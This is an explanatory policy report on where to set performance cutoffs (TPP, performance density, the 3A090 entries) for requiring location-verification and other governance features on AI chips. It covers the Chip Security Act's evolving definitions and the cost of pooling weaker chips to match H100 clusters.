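# Which AI chips should have to carry governance features: where to set the performance cutoff

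## What a cutoff decides and how chips are measured

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the large matrix calculations that AI models need. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies such as Nvidia first designed for video games. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) do the same work. AI companies install thousands of accelerators in data centres. They use these chips first to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. They then run the trained model to produce output, which is called inference.

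The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China since October 2022, but officials think some still get there through third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sold there would be sent on to other countries. Licensing rules like these depend on knowing where a chip went after the sale, and usually nobody outside the buyer's company knows.

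A governance feature is a function in a chip's hardware, firmware or software that lets someone check or limit where or how the chip is used. Lawmakers have taken up location verification more than any other such feature. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

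A law that requires governance features must specify which chips need them. The term "AI chips" is too broad a definition, since phones, laptops and cars all contain circuits for the matrix arithmetic used in AI. Drafters therefore use a performance cutoff, a technical value at or above which a chip must have the features.

### Licences and features

The same numbers are used to decide which chips need an export licence and which must carry a governance feature. BIS has written detailed licensing rules and revised them several times. Which chips must carry a governance feature is still unsettled, and the bills in Congress that would mandate location verification mostly borrow the licensing numbers.

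Each export licence covers a particular transaction. After BIS rewrote its chip rules in October 2023, CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave the example of Nvidia's H100, a leading data-centre GPU at the time. An application to ship it to China would probably fail, while one to ship it to the Saudi subsidiary of a French cloud company would probably succeed. The chip's performance determined only whether the exporter had to apply. Under the November 2026 rule, the need for a licence also depends on how the buyer will use the chip. Exporters now need a licence for any destination if they know the chips will go into a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a client alert from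 the law firm Morrison Foerster.

If a governance feature needs its own circuitry, engineers have to design it into the chip long before the first sale. A cutoff for requiring such a feature therefore applies in practice to every unit of a chip model, including units that never leave the United States, unless the law covers only exports and the manufacturer is willing to build two versions.

Governments can also change a licensing decision much faster than a chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved licence applications for exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, effective on the day of publication. No agency can change a chip's circuits after it leaves the factory, although the manufacturer can update features in firmware.

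Mistakes also have different consequences. When a licence is refused, the seller loses the whole sale. A required feature still lets the sale go ahead, but it adds some cost to every chip above the cutoff. So a cutoff that BIS chose for licensing may turn out to be a good one for features, but not simply because it is already in the rules.

### Total processing performance

Nearly all of an AI model's computation is matrix multiplication, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*. To multiply two matrices, a chip repeatedly multiplies a number from one by a number from the other and adds the product to a running total. Engineers call this step a multiply-accumulate and write it D = A × B + C. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices gives 16 results, each of which takes four steps, for 64 in all. The first generation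 of Nvidia's tensor cores, the matrix circuits it began putting in its GPUs in 2017, did all 64 steps in one tick of the chip's clock.

Total processing performance (TPP) is a count of these steps. The formula stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the full control-list entry for AI chips:

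TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the datasheet. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the chip's total is the sum of their results.

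A chip can store numbers at different bit lengths, such as 16 bits or, less precisely, 8 or 4. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, and a typical accelerator processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, which cancels most of that difference. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

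Take the H100, in the version that Nvidia sells for large servers. It performs about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit floating point (FP16), the format long usual for training:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

In 8-bit floating point (FP8), the H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 again comes to about 15,800. When formats give different results, BIS takes the highest. The H100 also does 64-bit arithmetic, which physicists and weather forecasters need, at about 67 trillion operations per second on its tensor cores. Multiplying 67 by 64 gives about 4,290, which is under BIS's top cutoff of 4,800. Without the highest-result rule, a seller could have used that figure to classify one of the strongest AI chips of its day as below the cutoff.

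The 989 figure is half the number that Nvidia prints most prominently. The larger number assumes a sparse matrix, in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip those zeros since 2020. BIS counts only the rate for dense matrices, the ordinary kind in which any value may matter. Any model can run at the dense rate, but a developer gets the sparse rate only by forcing zeros into the required pattern, which makes some models less accurate. Using the sparse figure would double the H100's TPP to about 31,700.

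Both rules come into play with a gaming card. Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5090 in January 2025 as the top of its gaming range and advertised 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, which sounds like more than three H100s. But that figure is for 4-bit numbers and sparse matrices. Halving it for dense matrices gives 1,676, and

1,676 × 4 ≈ 6,700

The card's dense 8-bit rate, 838 trillion, gives the same result. The RTX 5090's TPP is therefore a little over two-fifths of the H100's and well above 4,800, although Nvidia designed the card for gaming.

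Multiplying by bit length works less well for low-precision formats when halving the bit length does not exactly double the speed. Nvidia's tensor cores have handled formats under 8 bits natively since 2024, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. If a chip's 4-bit mode runs exactly twice as fast as its 8-bit mode, its TPP stays the same. If the 4-bit mode runs three times as fast, TPP rises by half, even though the chip is no better at work that needs 8 or 16 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise a well-known estimate of Nvidia's progress for a cruder version of this problem. It compared 16-bit speeds from older chips with 4-bit speeds from newer ones, without any correction, and showed nearly double the growth that they found.

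TPP is also a theoretical peak, which BIS takes from the manufacturer's own manual or brochure. Real workloads run below it, and how far below depends on the software and on how quickly data reaches the arithmetic circuits. Relying on the manufacturer's figure hardly matters for most purposes, because a company trying to attract customers has little reason to understate its product's performance. It matters more when a lower figure would let the company sell in a market otherwise closed to it. Under the January 2026 policy, every shipment to China needs confirmation from an independent laboratory in the United States. The laboratory may test a sample from the batch, and it must have no financial stake in any party to the deal.

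Factories that make chips for other companies have a harder time determining TPP. CSET pointed out that they had no technology for working it out from a customer's design files, so they relied on what the customer told them. To deal with this, BIS introduced a rule in January 2025 under which a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it can show otherwise, for instance with a datasheet from a designer BIS has approved, or with an estimate that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. (The November 2026 rule narrows these options for designers from some countries.) Transistor count is a poor measure of AI performance, but a factory can estimate it from the die area and manufacturing process, both of which it knows.

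TPP can be added up across chips, so rules can also use it to set thresholds for whole data centres. Morrison Foerster reports that the data-centre threshold in the November 2026 rule is an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000. That is about 760 H100s.

### Performance density

Performance density is TPP divided by the applicable die area in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. BIS counts the area of every logic die with non-planar transistors, the raised, three-dimensional kind that manufacturers generally use at the 16-nanometre generation and below. CSET noted, from a briefing by a Commerce Department official, that on-chip caches count towards the area but separate stacks of memory in the same package do not.

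The H100's die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19. The RTX 5090 has a die of about 750 square millimetres and a density of about 9.

CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. A newer manufacturing process fits more arithmetic into each square millimetre, usually for less electricity. A buyer could therefore combine many small, efficient chips into a large amount of computing power at an affordable cost. Matching that total with older, bulkier chips would require much more hardware and a much larger power bill.

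Under the current rules, density alone can decide how strictly a chip is controlled. Suppose three data-centre chips all have a TPP of 2,000, so they do the same amount of arithmetic per second. The first has a die of 300 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 6.7 and puts it under the strictest part of the entry. The second has a die of 500 square millimetres and a density of 4, so it falls under a milder part. The third uses 1,000 square millimetres of silicon, probably in several dies, which lowers its density to 2, and BIS does not control it. A designer can therefore loosen the controls on a chip by using more silicon, though this is expensive.

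### Memory and interconnect bandwidth

A chip's arithmetic circuits are idle when data does not reach them in time. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read and write its attached memory, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s). The term in US rules is "total DRAM bandwidth", after the type of memory chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it to include memory both inside the chip's package and beside it on the board.

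Memory bandwidth is the usual stand-in for how well a chip runs large language models, as opposed to training them. To write a reply, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new fragment of text, but it does comparatively little arithmetic on them. TPP doesn't measure this bandwidth. The H100 and the H200 have the same arithmetic rate, and so the same TPP, but the H100 reads its memory at about 3,350 GB/s and the H200 at about 4,800, which makes the H200 noticeably faster at generating text.

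Del Sozzo and colleagues found that dense FP16 performance in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. As a result, a chip's TPP has become a worse guide to its bandwidth.

Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. BIS adds up the transfer rates in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, excluding links to other chips in the same package. The measure is a proxy for how well many accelerators work as one machine, which training a large model requires. BIS now also requires any link to memory that does not count as interconnect to count as memory bandwidth, so that no memory link goes uncounted.

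Neither interconnect bandwidth nor memory bandwidth now determines whether an AI processor is on the control list. Interconnect bandwidth did under the first version of the rules. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to that version, gives the limit as 600 GB/s, and a chip was controlled only if it reached both that limit and a processing threshold. BIS dropped the bandwidth limit a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just under it. Memory bandwidth has affected how officials review export applications since the January 2026 policy. An application to export an accelerator to China can get case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s, and the exporter meets further conditions. If the chip exceeds either limit, the application faces a presumption of denial.

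### The lines in force

The US control list gives each type of product a code. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the original criteria for 3A090 with two paragraphs, a and b (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The table follows the text BIS published in February 2025. BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule lists changes to destinations, end uses and the duties of factories, but none to the values in the table.

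| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | If the chip is not designed or marketed for data centres |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | Covered, but licence exceptions may apply |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Covered only if TPP is 4,800 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 or more, below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, below 5.92 | Not covered |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, below 5.92 | Covered only if TPP is 4,800 or more |

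(A further paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.)

Paragraph a covers the chips that BIS cares about most, and paragraph b covers somewhat weaker or less dense data-centre chips for which an exporter may be able to use a licence exception (a standing permission with conditions). The H100 meets both tests in paragraph a by a wide margin. Nvidia's A100, its leading data-centre chip of 2020, has a TPP of about 5,000 and a density of about 6, just over paragraph a's thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92.

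Building a product from weaker parts does not exempt it from the table. CSET explained that BIS applies the values at the highest level of integration up to the circuit board, so two chips with a TPP of 3,000 each count as 6,000 if they share a board. Two boards in the same server still count as two products for this purpose, although the server may fall under 4A090.

The last column of the table reflects whether the chip is "designed or marketed" for use in data centres. If it isn't, and its TPP is below 4,800, neither paragraph applies. According to CSET, BIS and companies' lawyers look at whether the chip has features that only a data centre would want, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and at how the company presents it in public, for example in press releases and datasheets. Either having such features or being presented as a chip for data centres is enough to make it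 a data-centre chip.

Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, the next card down from the RTX 5090, shows how the test works. Its TPP is about 3,600 and its die measures about 378 square millimetres, for a density of about 9.5. Those values would put it in paragraph a.2, but Nvidia builds and sells it for games, so 3A090 doesn't cover it. If Nvidia put the same silicon on a server board and advertised it to cloud companies, it would need a licence to export that board to China. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,700, which is above the level where the test stops applying, so selling it for games doesn't exempt it. Nvidia could avoid needing a licence for it only through a licence exception.

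So the test depends on the product and how a company sells it, and only indirectly on what the silicon can do. That works for licensing, where an official considers a named product and a named buyer, but it suits a feature mandate less well. A location-verification circuit on the die would be in both the gaming card and the server board, even if the law covered only one of them. Manufacturers would probably build the same die for both and switch the circuit on only where the law required it. It would then matter how hard the circuit is to switch back off.

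### Two ways for a line to be wrong

A cutoff can be set too high, leaving capable chips uncovered. If the only criterion were a TPP cutoff of 4,800, the RTX 5080 would not have to carry governance features, yet five of them add up to more TPP than one H100. They would be a poor substitute for training a large model because gaming cards have slow connections to each other, but those connections hardly matter for running a model that fits on a single card. How serious this error is depends on how many such chips exist and whether anyone can put them to work together, which a chip's specifications do not show.

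The cutoff can also be so low that it covers harmless chips. Microsoft requires the AI processor in laptops labeled Copilot+ PCs to perform at least 40 trillion operations per second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 320. A cutoff of 300 would therefore require the makers of ordinary office laptops to build in location verification, and whoever runs the checks would have to track millions of machines that no government wants to find. The control list does have an even lower threshold, in entry 3A991.p from October 2022, which ArentFox Schiff reports starts at 8 trillion operations per second. That threshold has been tolerable because the controls are light, and a governance feature that cost almost nothing might justify a low cutoff in the same way.

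Moving a single threshold reduces one of these errors but increases the other. BIS faced this trade-off in 2023. In CSET's reading, officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600 because a Chinese company might train large models on a larger number of weaker data-centre chips. On its own, a threshold of 1,600 would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming cards, which the government did not want to control. BIS used density to exclude most of the old chips and the data-centre test to exclude most of the gaming cards. This made the rule more complicated, with four sets of values and a judgement about marketing instead of one number that anyone could look up.

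## The case for reusing the export-control line

3A090 is complicated, but it is already in use, and people who want governance features to start at the same line see this as its main strength. A company that exports accelerators already has to work out each product's TPP and performance density to find out whether to apply for a licence, and it records the result as a control-list code. If a law on governance features covers every product with that code, the company knows from the first day which of its products are affected. A new definition would need new guidance, and the company would have to classify its whole range again.

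Supporters also argue that smuggling happens mostly above the line. A Chinese company can usually buy a chip below the line openly, so it has no reason to pay a smuggler for one, and checking the chip's location would rarely reveal anything illegal. There are exceptions, since the United States restricts much less powerful goods for some buyers, such as Iran and companies on its Entity List. Above the line, the licence requirement creates a black market. Smuggling a server is about equally risky whatever chips it contains, so smugglers will prefer the most powerful ones available. If location verification is meant to enforce licences, it should be required on the chips that need a licence.

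Using one line for both purposes also lets the government offer looser export controls in exchange for governance features. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) is a proposed replacement text for a bill on location verification. One of its stated aims is for better detection of smuggling to allow looser export controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. The government can offer that relief only on chips it controls. A company whose chips already ship without a licence would pay for the feature and get no relief in return.

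### How the Chip Security Act defines its products

The Chip Security Act is the main attempt to put this view into law. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require security mechanisms for advanced chips sent abroad. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the House version. Huizenga later rewrote the bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

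The Act refers to control-list codes instead of setting its own performance values, so if BIS changed the values in 3A090, the Act's coverage would change without a vote in Congress. A change in how BIS treats licence applications would not affect coverage. Nvidia's H200, for example, became easier to sell to China in January 2026, but it still falls under 3A090, so the Act would cover it.

| Version | Products covered | Data-centre limit | What Commerce must require |
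|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | 3A090, 4A090, two related codes, and successor or similar codes | None | Location verification within 180 days |
| July 2025 draft | The same codes | Commerce may limit coverage to products marketed for AI data centres | Location verification within one year |
| June 2026 amendment | 3A090, 4A090, all related codes, and functionally equivalent or substantially similar items | Excludes products not designed or marketed for data centres, as well as CPUs and network switches | Within one year, a mechanism to verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a country of concern |

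BIS uses the related codes, which end in ".z", for products that belong in another entry but also reach the values in 3A090 or 4A090. A server with strong encryption, for example, may belong under 5A002, the entry for encryption hardware. The 2025 versions named only 3A001.z and 4A003.z. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) added 5A002.z and the remaining related codes, which makes it harder for a product to escape coverage because of another feature.

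The June 2026 amendment makes a bigger change with the words "functionally equivalent". The 2025 versions extended coverage to similar codes, which BIS would have had to create first, while the amendment extends it to similar items. On a broad reading, this could include a chip designed to fall just under a 3A090 value, since it does nearly the same work as the chips above. But the wording also weakens the main argument for borrowing the line. Because the amendment gives no test for equivalence, a company that knows its chip's TPP still can't calculate whether Commerce will consider the chip equivalent to another one.

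The limit to data-centre products also changed. In July 2025 it depended only on how a product was marketed, so a company might have been able to take a product out of the Act by changing its marketing. Huizenga kept that wording in a discussion draft that August, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025). The June 2026 amendment uses "designed or marketed", the same phrase as 3A090, and makes the exclusion of other products part of the definition. The Secretary must keep revising the definition to preserve that exclusion.

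As a result, the Act does not quite reuse the export-control line. The RTX 5090 is powerful enough to fall under 3A090 even though Nvidia sells it for games, but under the June amendment no one would have to check where it went. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that the chips which need licences are the ones worth checking. The amendment probably excludes gaming cards because a very large number of households buy them and would object to being tracked.

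The other two exclusions, for central processing units (CPUs) and network switches, matter less. A CPU runs a computer's general programs, and a switch passes data between machines. An AI data centre needs both, but its accelerators do most of the matrix arithmetic. The amendment excludes a switch chip only if routing traffic is its dominant function, so a company could not exempt an accelerator by adding some networking to it.

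### Exports only, on existing hardware

The June amendment does not apply to chips inside the United States. The duty begins when someone exports a covered chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country, which in US export law includes a change of user. An H100 that a Malaysian company bought in 2024 would therefore come under the rule if the company resold it locally, but not if the company kept using it.

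The exemption for chips in the United States leaves a gap even in the fight against smuggling. A smuggler can buy servers from an American reseller and ship them abroad under a false description. That is legally an export, so the chips should have a security mechanism, but the smuggler is unlikely to install one. Manufacturers could close the gap by putting the same software on every chip, including those for American customers, but the amendment does not require this.

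The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. The July 2025 draft ruled out a mandate for "hardware-based" verification, which could have excluded any method that relied on the chip's circuits. The newer wording leaves room for software that uses security features already built into a chip, such as a stored cryptographic key.

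Using software makes it much easier to borrow a line from licensing. Unlike a new circuit, software can be added to chips designed years ago, and the manufacturer can leave it off products below the line. If BIS moved the line, nobody would have to redesign a chip. The duty also falls on the company that designs the chip, not the factory that makes it, unless one company does both. This helps because the designer knows the chip's TPP, which factories have struggled to work out.

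The drawback is that a chip's owner can usually tamper with software more easily than with a dedicated circuit. The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or anything else that might hinder the chip's functions. The 3A090 line looks cheap to apply under this Act partly because the Act requires so little of the chip.

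Under the Act, the 3A090 line determines which chips someone must account for, but those chips would not always need a governance feature. The amendment's definition of a "chip security mechanism" includes timing a chip's replies to a trusted server, periodic audits at the buyer's site, and periodic attestations, in which a company confirms that all its chips are accounted for. Commerce would choose among these and could choose differently for different regions and companies. An American cloud company with a data centre in Norway might only have to attest, as long as it kept secure control of the chips' operation, repair and disposal.

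How much audits would catch depends on how Commerce runs them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the committee version calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but this objection doesn't depend on legal expertise. Checking serial numbers would make it harder to pass off borrowed chips as the originals, but a company with enough notice could still bring the originals back for the audit.

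Nvidia is already moving towards software checks without a mandate. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. This supports the claim that checks on data-centre chips are feasible with current hardware. It is weaker evidence on whether to reuse the export-control line, since Nvidia can set conditions for its customers without any legal definition of an AI chip.

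### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026. The sponsors' statements in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) are about smuggling and China. Brian Mast, its chairman, said the country needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, wanted to deny adversaries computing power. Bill Huizenga presented the bill as a way to spread security practices that already worked.

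The wording became weaker as the bill advanced. The committee's version, as Rehman quotes it, called for reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment would require only what Commerce recommends to Congress, and the department would have to send those recommendations within 210 days of enactment. Commerce would then have to issue a final rule within a year of enactment, whereas the May 2025 bill gave exporters 180 days to add location verification, according to PolicyRisk's online summary, *Chip Security Act*.

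Huizenga wrote the June amendment for the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In the Senate, the plan was to include the Chip Security Act in a package of amendments with two other bills, according to Senator Banks's office (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. But on July 23 the Senate withdrew the motion to take up its defence bill (BillTrack50, 2026).

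The administration did not seem eager for more controls. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three in the defense bill.

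As of December 4, Congress had not released the final text, which was expected within days. The negotiators could still change the definition of a covered product, and a few words would make a large difference. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, described the aim as tagging "any chip that leaves the United States", but the June amendment covers far less than that.

### An imperfect threshold as a proof of concept

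Researchers considering more ambitious features have also pointed to 3A090. Onni Aarne and James Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers secure hardware that would sit alongside an accelerator and enforce rules on what it may compute. Countries could agree on those rules and update them later. Such an agreement would have to define which chips it covered, and any technical definition will misclassify some. Aarne and Petrie argue that an imperfect threshold is still workable and treat 3A090 as a proof of concept.

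The history of 3A090 supports the view that regulators can write a workable technical definition of an AI chip. BIS wrote one, and companies have classified products by it since 2022. Such a definition can be useful even if it misclassifies some chips, as long as the chips it leaves out are too weak, or too expensive to gather and run in large numbers, to defeat the purpose of the rule.

But the threshold has also needed upkeep. BIS had to replace its first version after a year because Nvidia had designed chips to avoid it. A national agency can make such corrections quickly, but countries that had written a threshold into a treaty would have to agree on each one, and some might profit from leaving a loophole open. 3A090 is also a licensing rule, which companies follow to make sales. We can infer little from its record about whether they would classify chips as accurately if classification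 permanently limited what their customers could compute.

### A line for China and a limit on training

The chips worth smuggling are above the export-control line, but partly because the line makes them worth smuggling. If BIS lowered the TPP cutoff to 1,000, chips just above 1,000 would need licences, and a black market in them would develop. This is a reason for a feature meant to enforce export licences to follow the licensing line, wherever that is, but it is not evidence that the line is in the right place for another purpose.

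Some proponents of governance features have another purpose, which is to let governments detect or limit the training of dangerous models anywhere, whoever the developer is. The Chip Security Act's exemption for chips in the United States would defeat that purpose. An American company could train a model on 100,000 H100s in Texas without any duty under the Act, while the same chips in a Norwegian data centre would have to be accounted for. This difference makes sense for keeping chips out of China, but not for controlling the training of dangerous models.

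The values in 3A090 would fit poorly too, even if a law applied them everywhere. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,500 is below every TPP threshold in the entry, but about 105,000 of them have the same peak arithmetic performance as 10,000 H100s. They would use more electricity and be harder to connect. An export control can still succeed in that case, because it has made training more expensive for a rival. But a developer who used these chips to get around a limit on training would have evaded the limit, though at greater expense.

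Performance density causes a similar problem, because a designer can take some chips out of 3A090 by using more silicon for the same TPP. The larger chip still does as much arithmetic, which is what a limit on training is meant to control.

A limit on training would also have to include chips that no American company makes. A foreign direct product rule applies US export law to some foreign products that depend on American technology, and the July 2025 draft would have authorised one for covered chips. The June 2026 amendment dropped that clause but leaves Commerce's existing powers in place. Neither version would put governance features on chips that China designs and manufactures for itself, so including those chips would require China's agreement.

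China would probably not agree to anything that looked like the present controls. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson who rejected the "negative content about China" in the Senate's defence bill and accused Washington of politicising trade. The United States first drew the export-control line to hold China back, so that line would be an awkward opening offer in talks about limits for everyone.

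A law or treaty about training could still use the export-control formula for TPP, which companies already know how to calculate. It could set its own cutoffs, drop the density and marketing tests, and cover domestic chips. The Chip Security Act uses the export-control cutoffs as well as the formula, which suits a law meant to catch smugglers.

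## The case for a low line that covers more chips

People who want to limit AI training care about a cluster's total computing power, which a per-chip cutoff does not limit. A developer who cannot get chips above the cutoff, or does not want their governance features, can pool a larger number of chips below it. Supporters of a low cutoff want to make this pooling as expensive as possible.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,840, so 10,000 of them have about 158 million. Matching that peak performance with chips just under the cutoff would take about 33,000 chips if the cutoff is 4,800, 66,000 if it is 2,400 and 99,000 if it is 1,600. In theory, enough chips could reach the total under any cutoff. Even Copilot+ laptops, with a TPP of 320, would match 10,000 H100s if someone could make 495,000 of them work together. The argument for a low line therefore depends on how quickly the difficulty and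 expense of combining chips grow as the chips get weaker, and on how many weaker chips are available.

### Why BIS reached below 4,800

BIS made the pooling argument when it rewrote 3A090 in October 2023. It explained in the Federal Register notice that the performance density threshold would stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". It also wrote that a developer with enough resources could train large AI systems on the weaker chips in paragraph b. These are reasons to set the cutoff below 4,800, but they don't favour 1,600 over, say, 1,000 or 2,000.

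Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) described the same loophole in *Wafer Wars*, but they were surprised that the new rule covered the L4, a small Nvidia data-centre chip. They thought even people who favoured strict controls on China did not want to restrict it. A single L4 has only about an eighth of the H100's TPP, but covering it makes more sense when many L4s are used together.

### What pooling costs

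The table shows how many of each chip would match the peak performance of 10,000 H100s, and how much power they would draw at Nvidia's rated maximum.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Chips needed | Power, chips alone | Covered by 3A090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 15,840 | 19 | 10,000 | 7 MW | Yes |
| L4 (2023) | 1,940 | 6.6 | 82,000 | 6 MW | Yes |
| RTX 5080 (2025, gaming) | 3,600 | 9.5 | 44,000 | 16 MW | No |
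| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 2.5 | 79,000 | 24 MW | No |

The L4 and the V100, an old data-centre chip, have almost the same TPP, but the V100s would need four times as much power as the L4s. The L4s would draw slightly less power than H100s with the same total TPP, although the extra servers and switches would probably cancel the saving. Because the L4 has a higher performance density, BIS covers it but not the V100, which is more expensive to run in large numbers.

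A government or a large company could afford the extra power for even the V100s, if it found a site with a big enough grid connection. They would draw about 17 megawatts more than the H100s. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $12 million a year, compared with around $300 million to buy the H100s.

Limited memory is a less obvious drawback of weaker chips. In a common training setup, each parameter takes up about 16 bytes, so a model with a trillion parameters needs 16 terabytes before any working space. That fills 200 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each, or about 670 L4s, which have 24. A large pool of L4s has plenty of memory in total, but the developer has to split the model into more pieces, and the chips have to send each other more data.

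How much this slows training depends on the network. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on training a model over the internet, gives typical speeds: hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in the same server, tens of gigabytes per second between servers in the same data centre, and hundreds of megabits per second over home internet connections. The home speed is about a thousandth of the speed between servers. Developers can partly design around slow links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on chips with reduced link speeds by splitting the model differently and limiting how many servers each piece of text had to reach.

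Using more chips also leads to more breakdowns. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from faulty GPUs or memory. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 99,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Mixing fast and slow chips causes further delay, because in ordinary training every chip waits for the slowest one. Software can reduce this delay. In tests on a model with a billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that their system still trained well when some machines were ten times as fast as others.

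Their main run used mostly gaming-class GPUs spread across many places. Overall, it processed 63% as much text per unit of peak computing power as a group of H100s in one data centre. If weak chips always lost that much efficiency, matching 10,000 H100s would take about 52,000 chips at a cutoff of 4,800, 105,000 at 2,400 and 157,000 at 1,600. This estimate is rough because chips in one building would have much faster links than Agora's did, but the system would also be far larger.

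Matching 10,000 H100s by pooling weaker chips looks expensive but possible for a wealthy developer at any of the three cutoffs, since companies already run sites with more than 100,000 accelerators. Matching 100,000 H100s under a cutoff of 1,600 would take 990,000 chips even with no loss of efficiency, and at Meta's failure rate one would break down about every three minutes. Pooling probably becomes impractical somewhere between those two sizes, so a low line is a better defence against the largest training runs than against moderate ones.

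### Limits on clusters

Some proposals for international agreements avoid the problem by counting the computing power of a whole cluster. The most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty to be led by the United States and China. The treaty would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a total TPP of 253,440) to be in a declared and monitored facility.

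Scher and colleagues count chips towards the same cluster, however powerful each chip is, if the chips are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on the same task over any network. They chose this approach partly because they see no sharp boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips.

The number 16 follows from the treaty's limits on training, which would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²². A developer with 16 undeclared H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, could pass the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to pass the threshold for the ban. Enforcement also affected the choice. The drafters expect governments to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to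 find. They also say the 16-chip limit might have to fall to eight.

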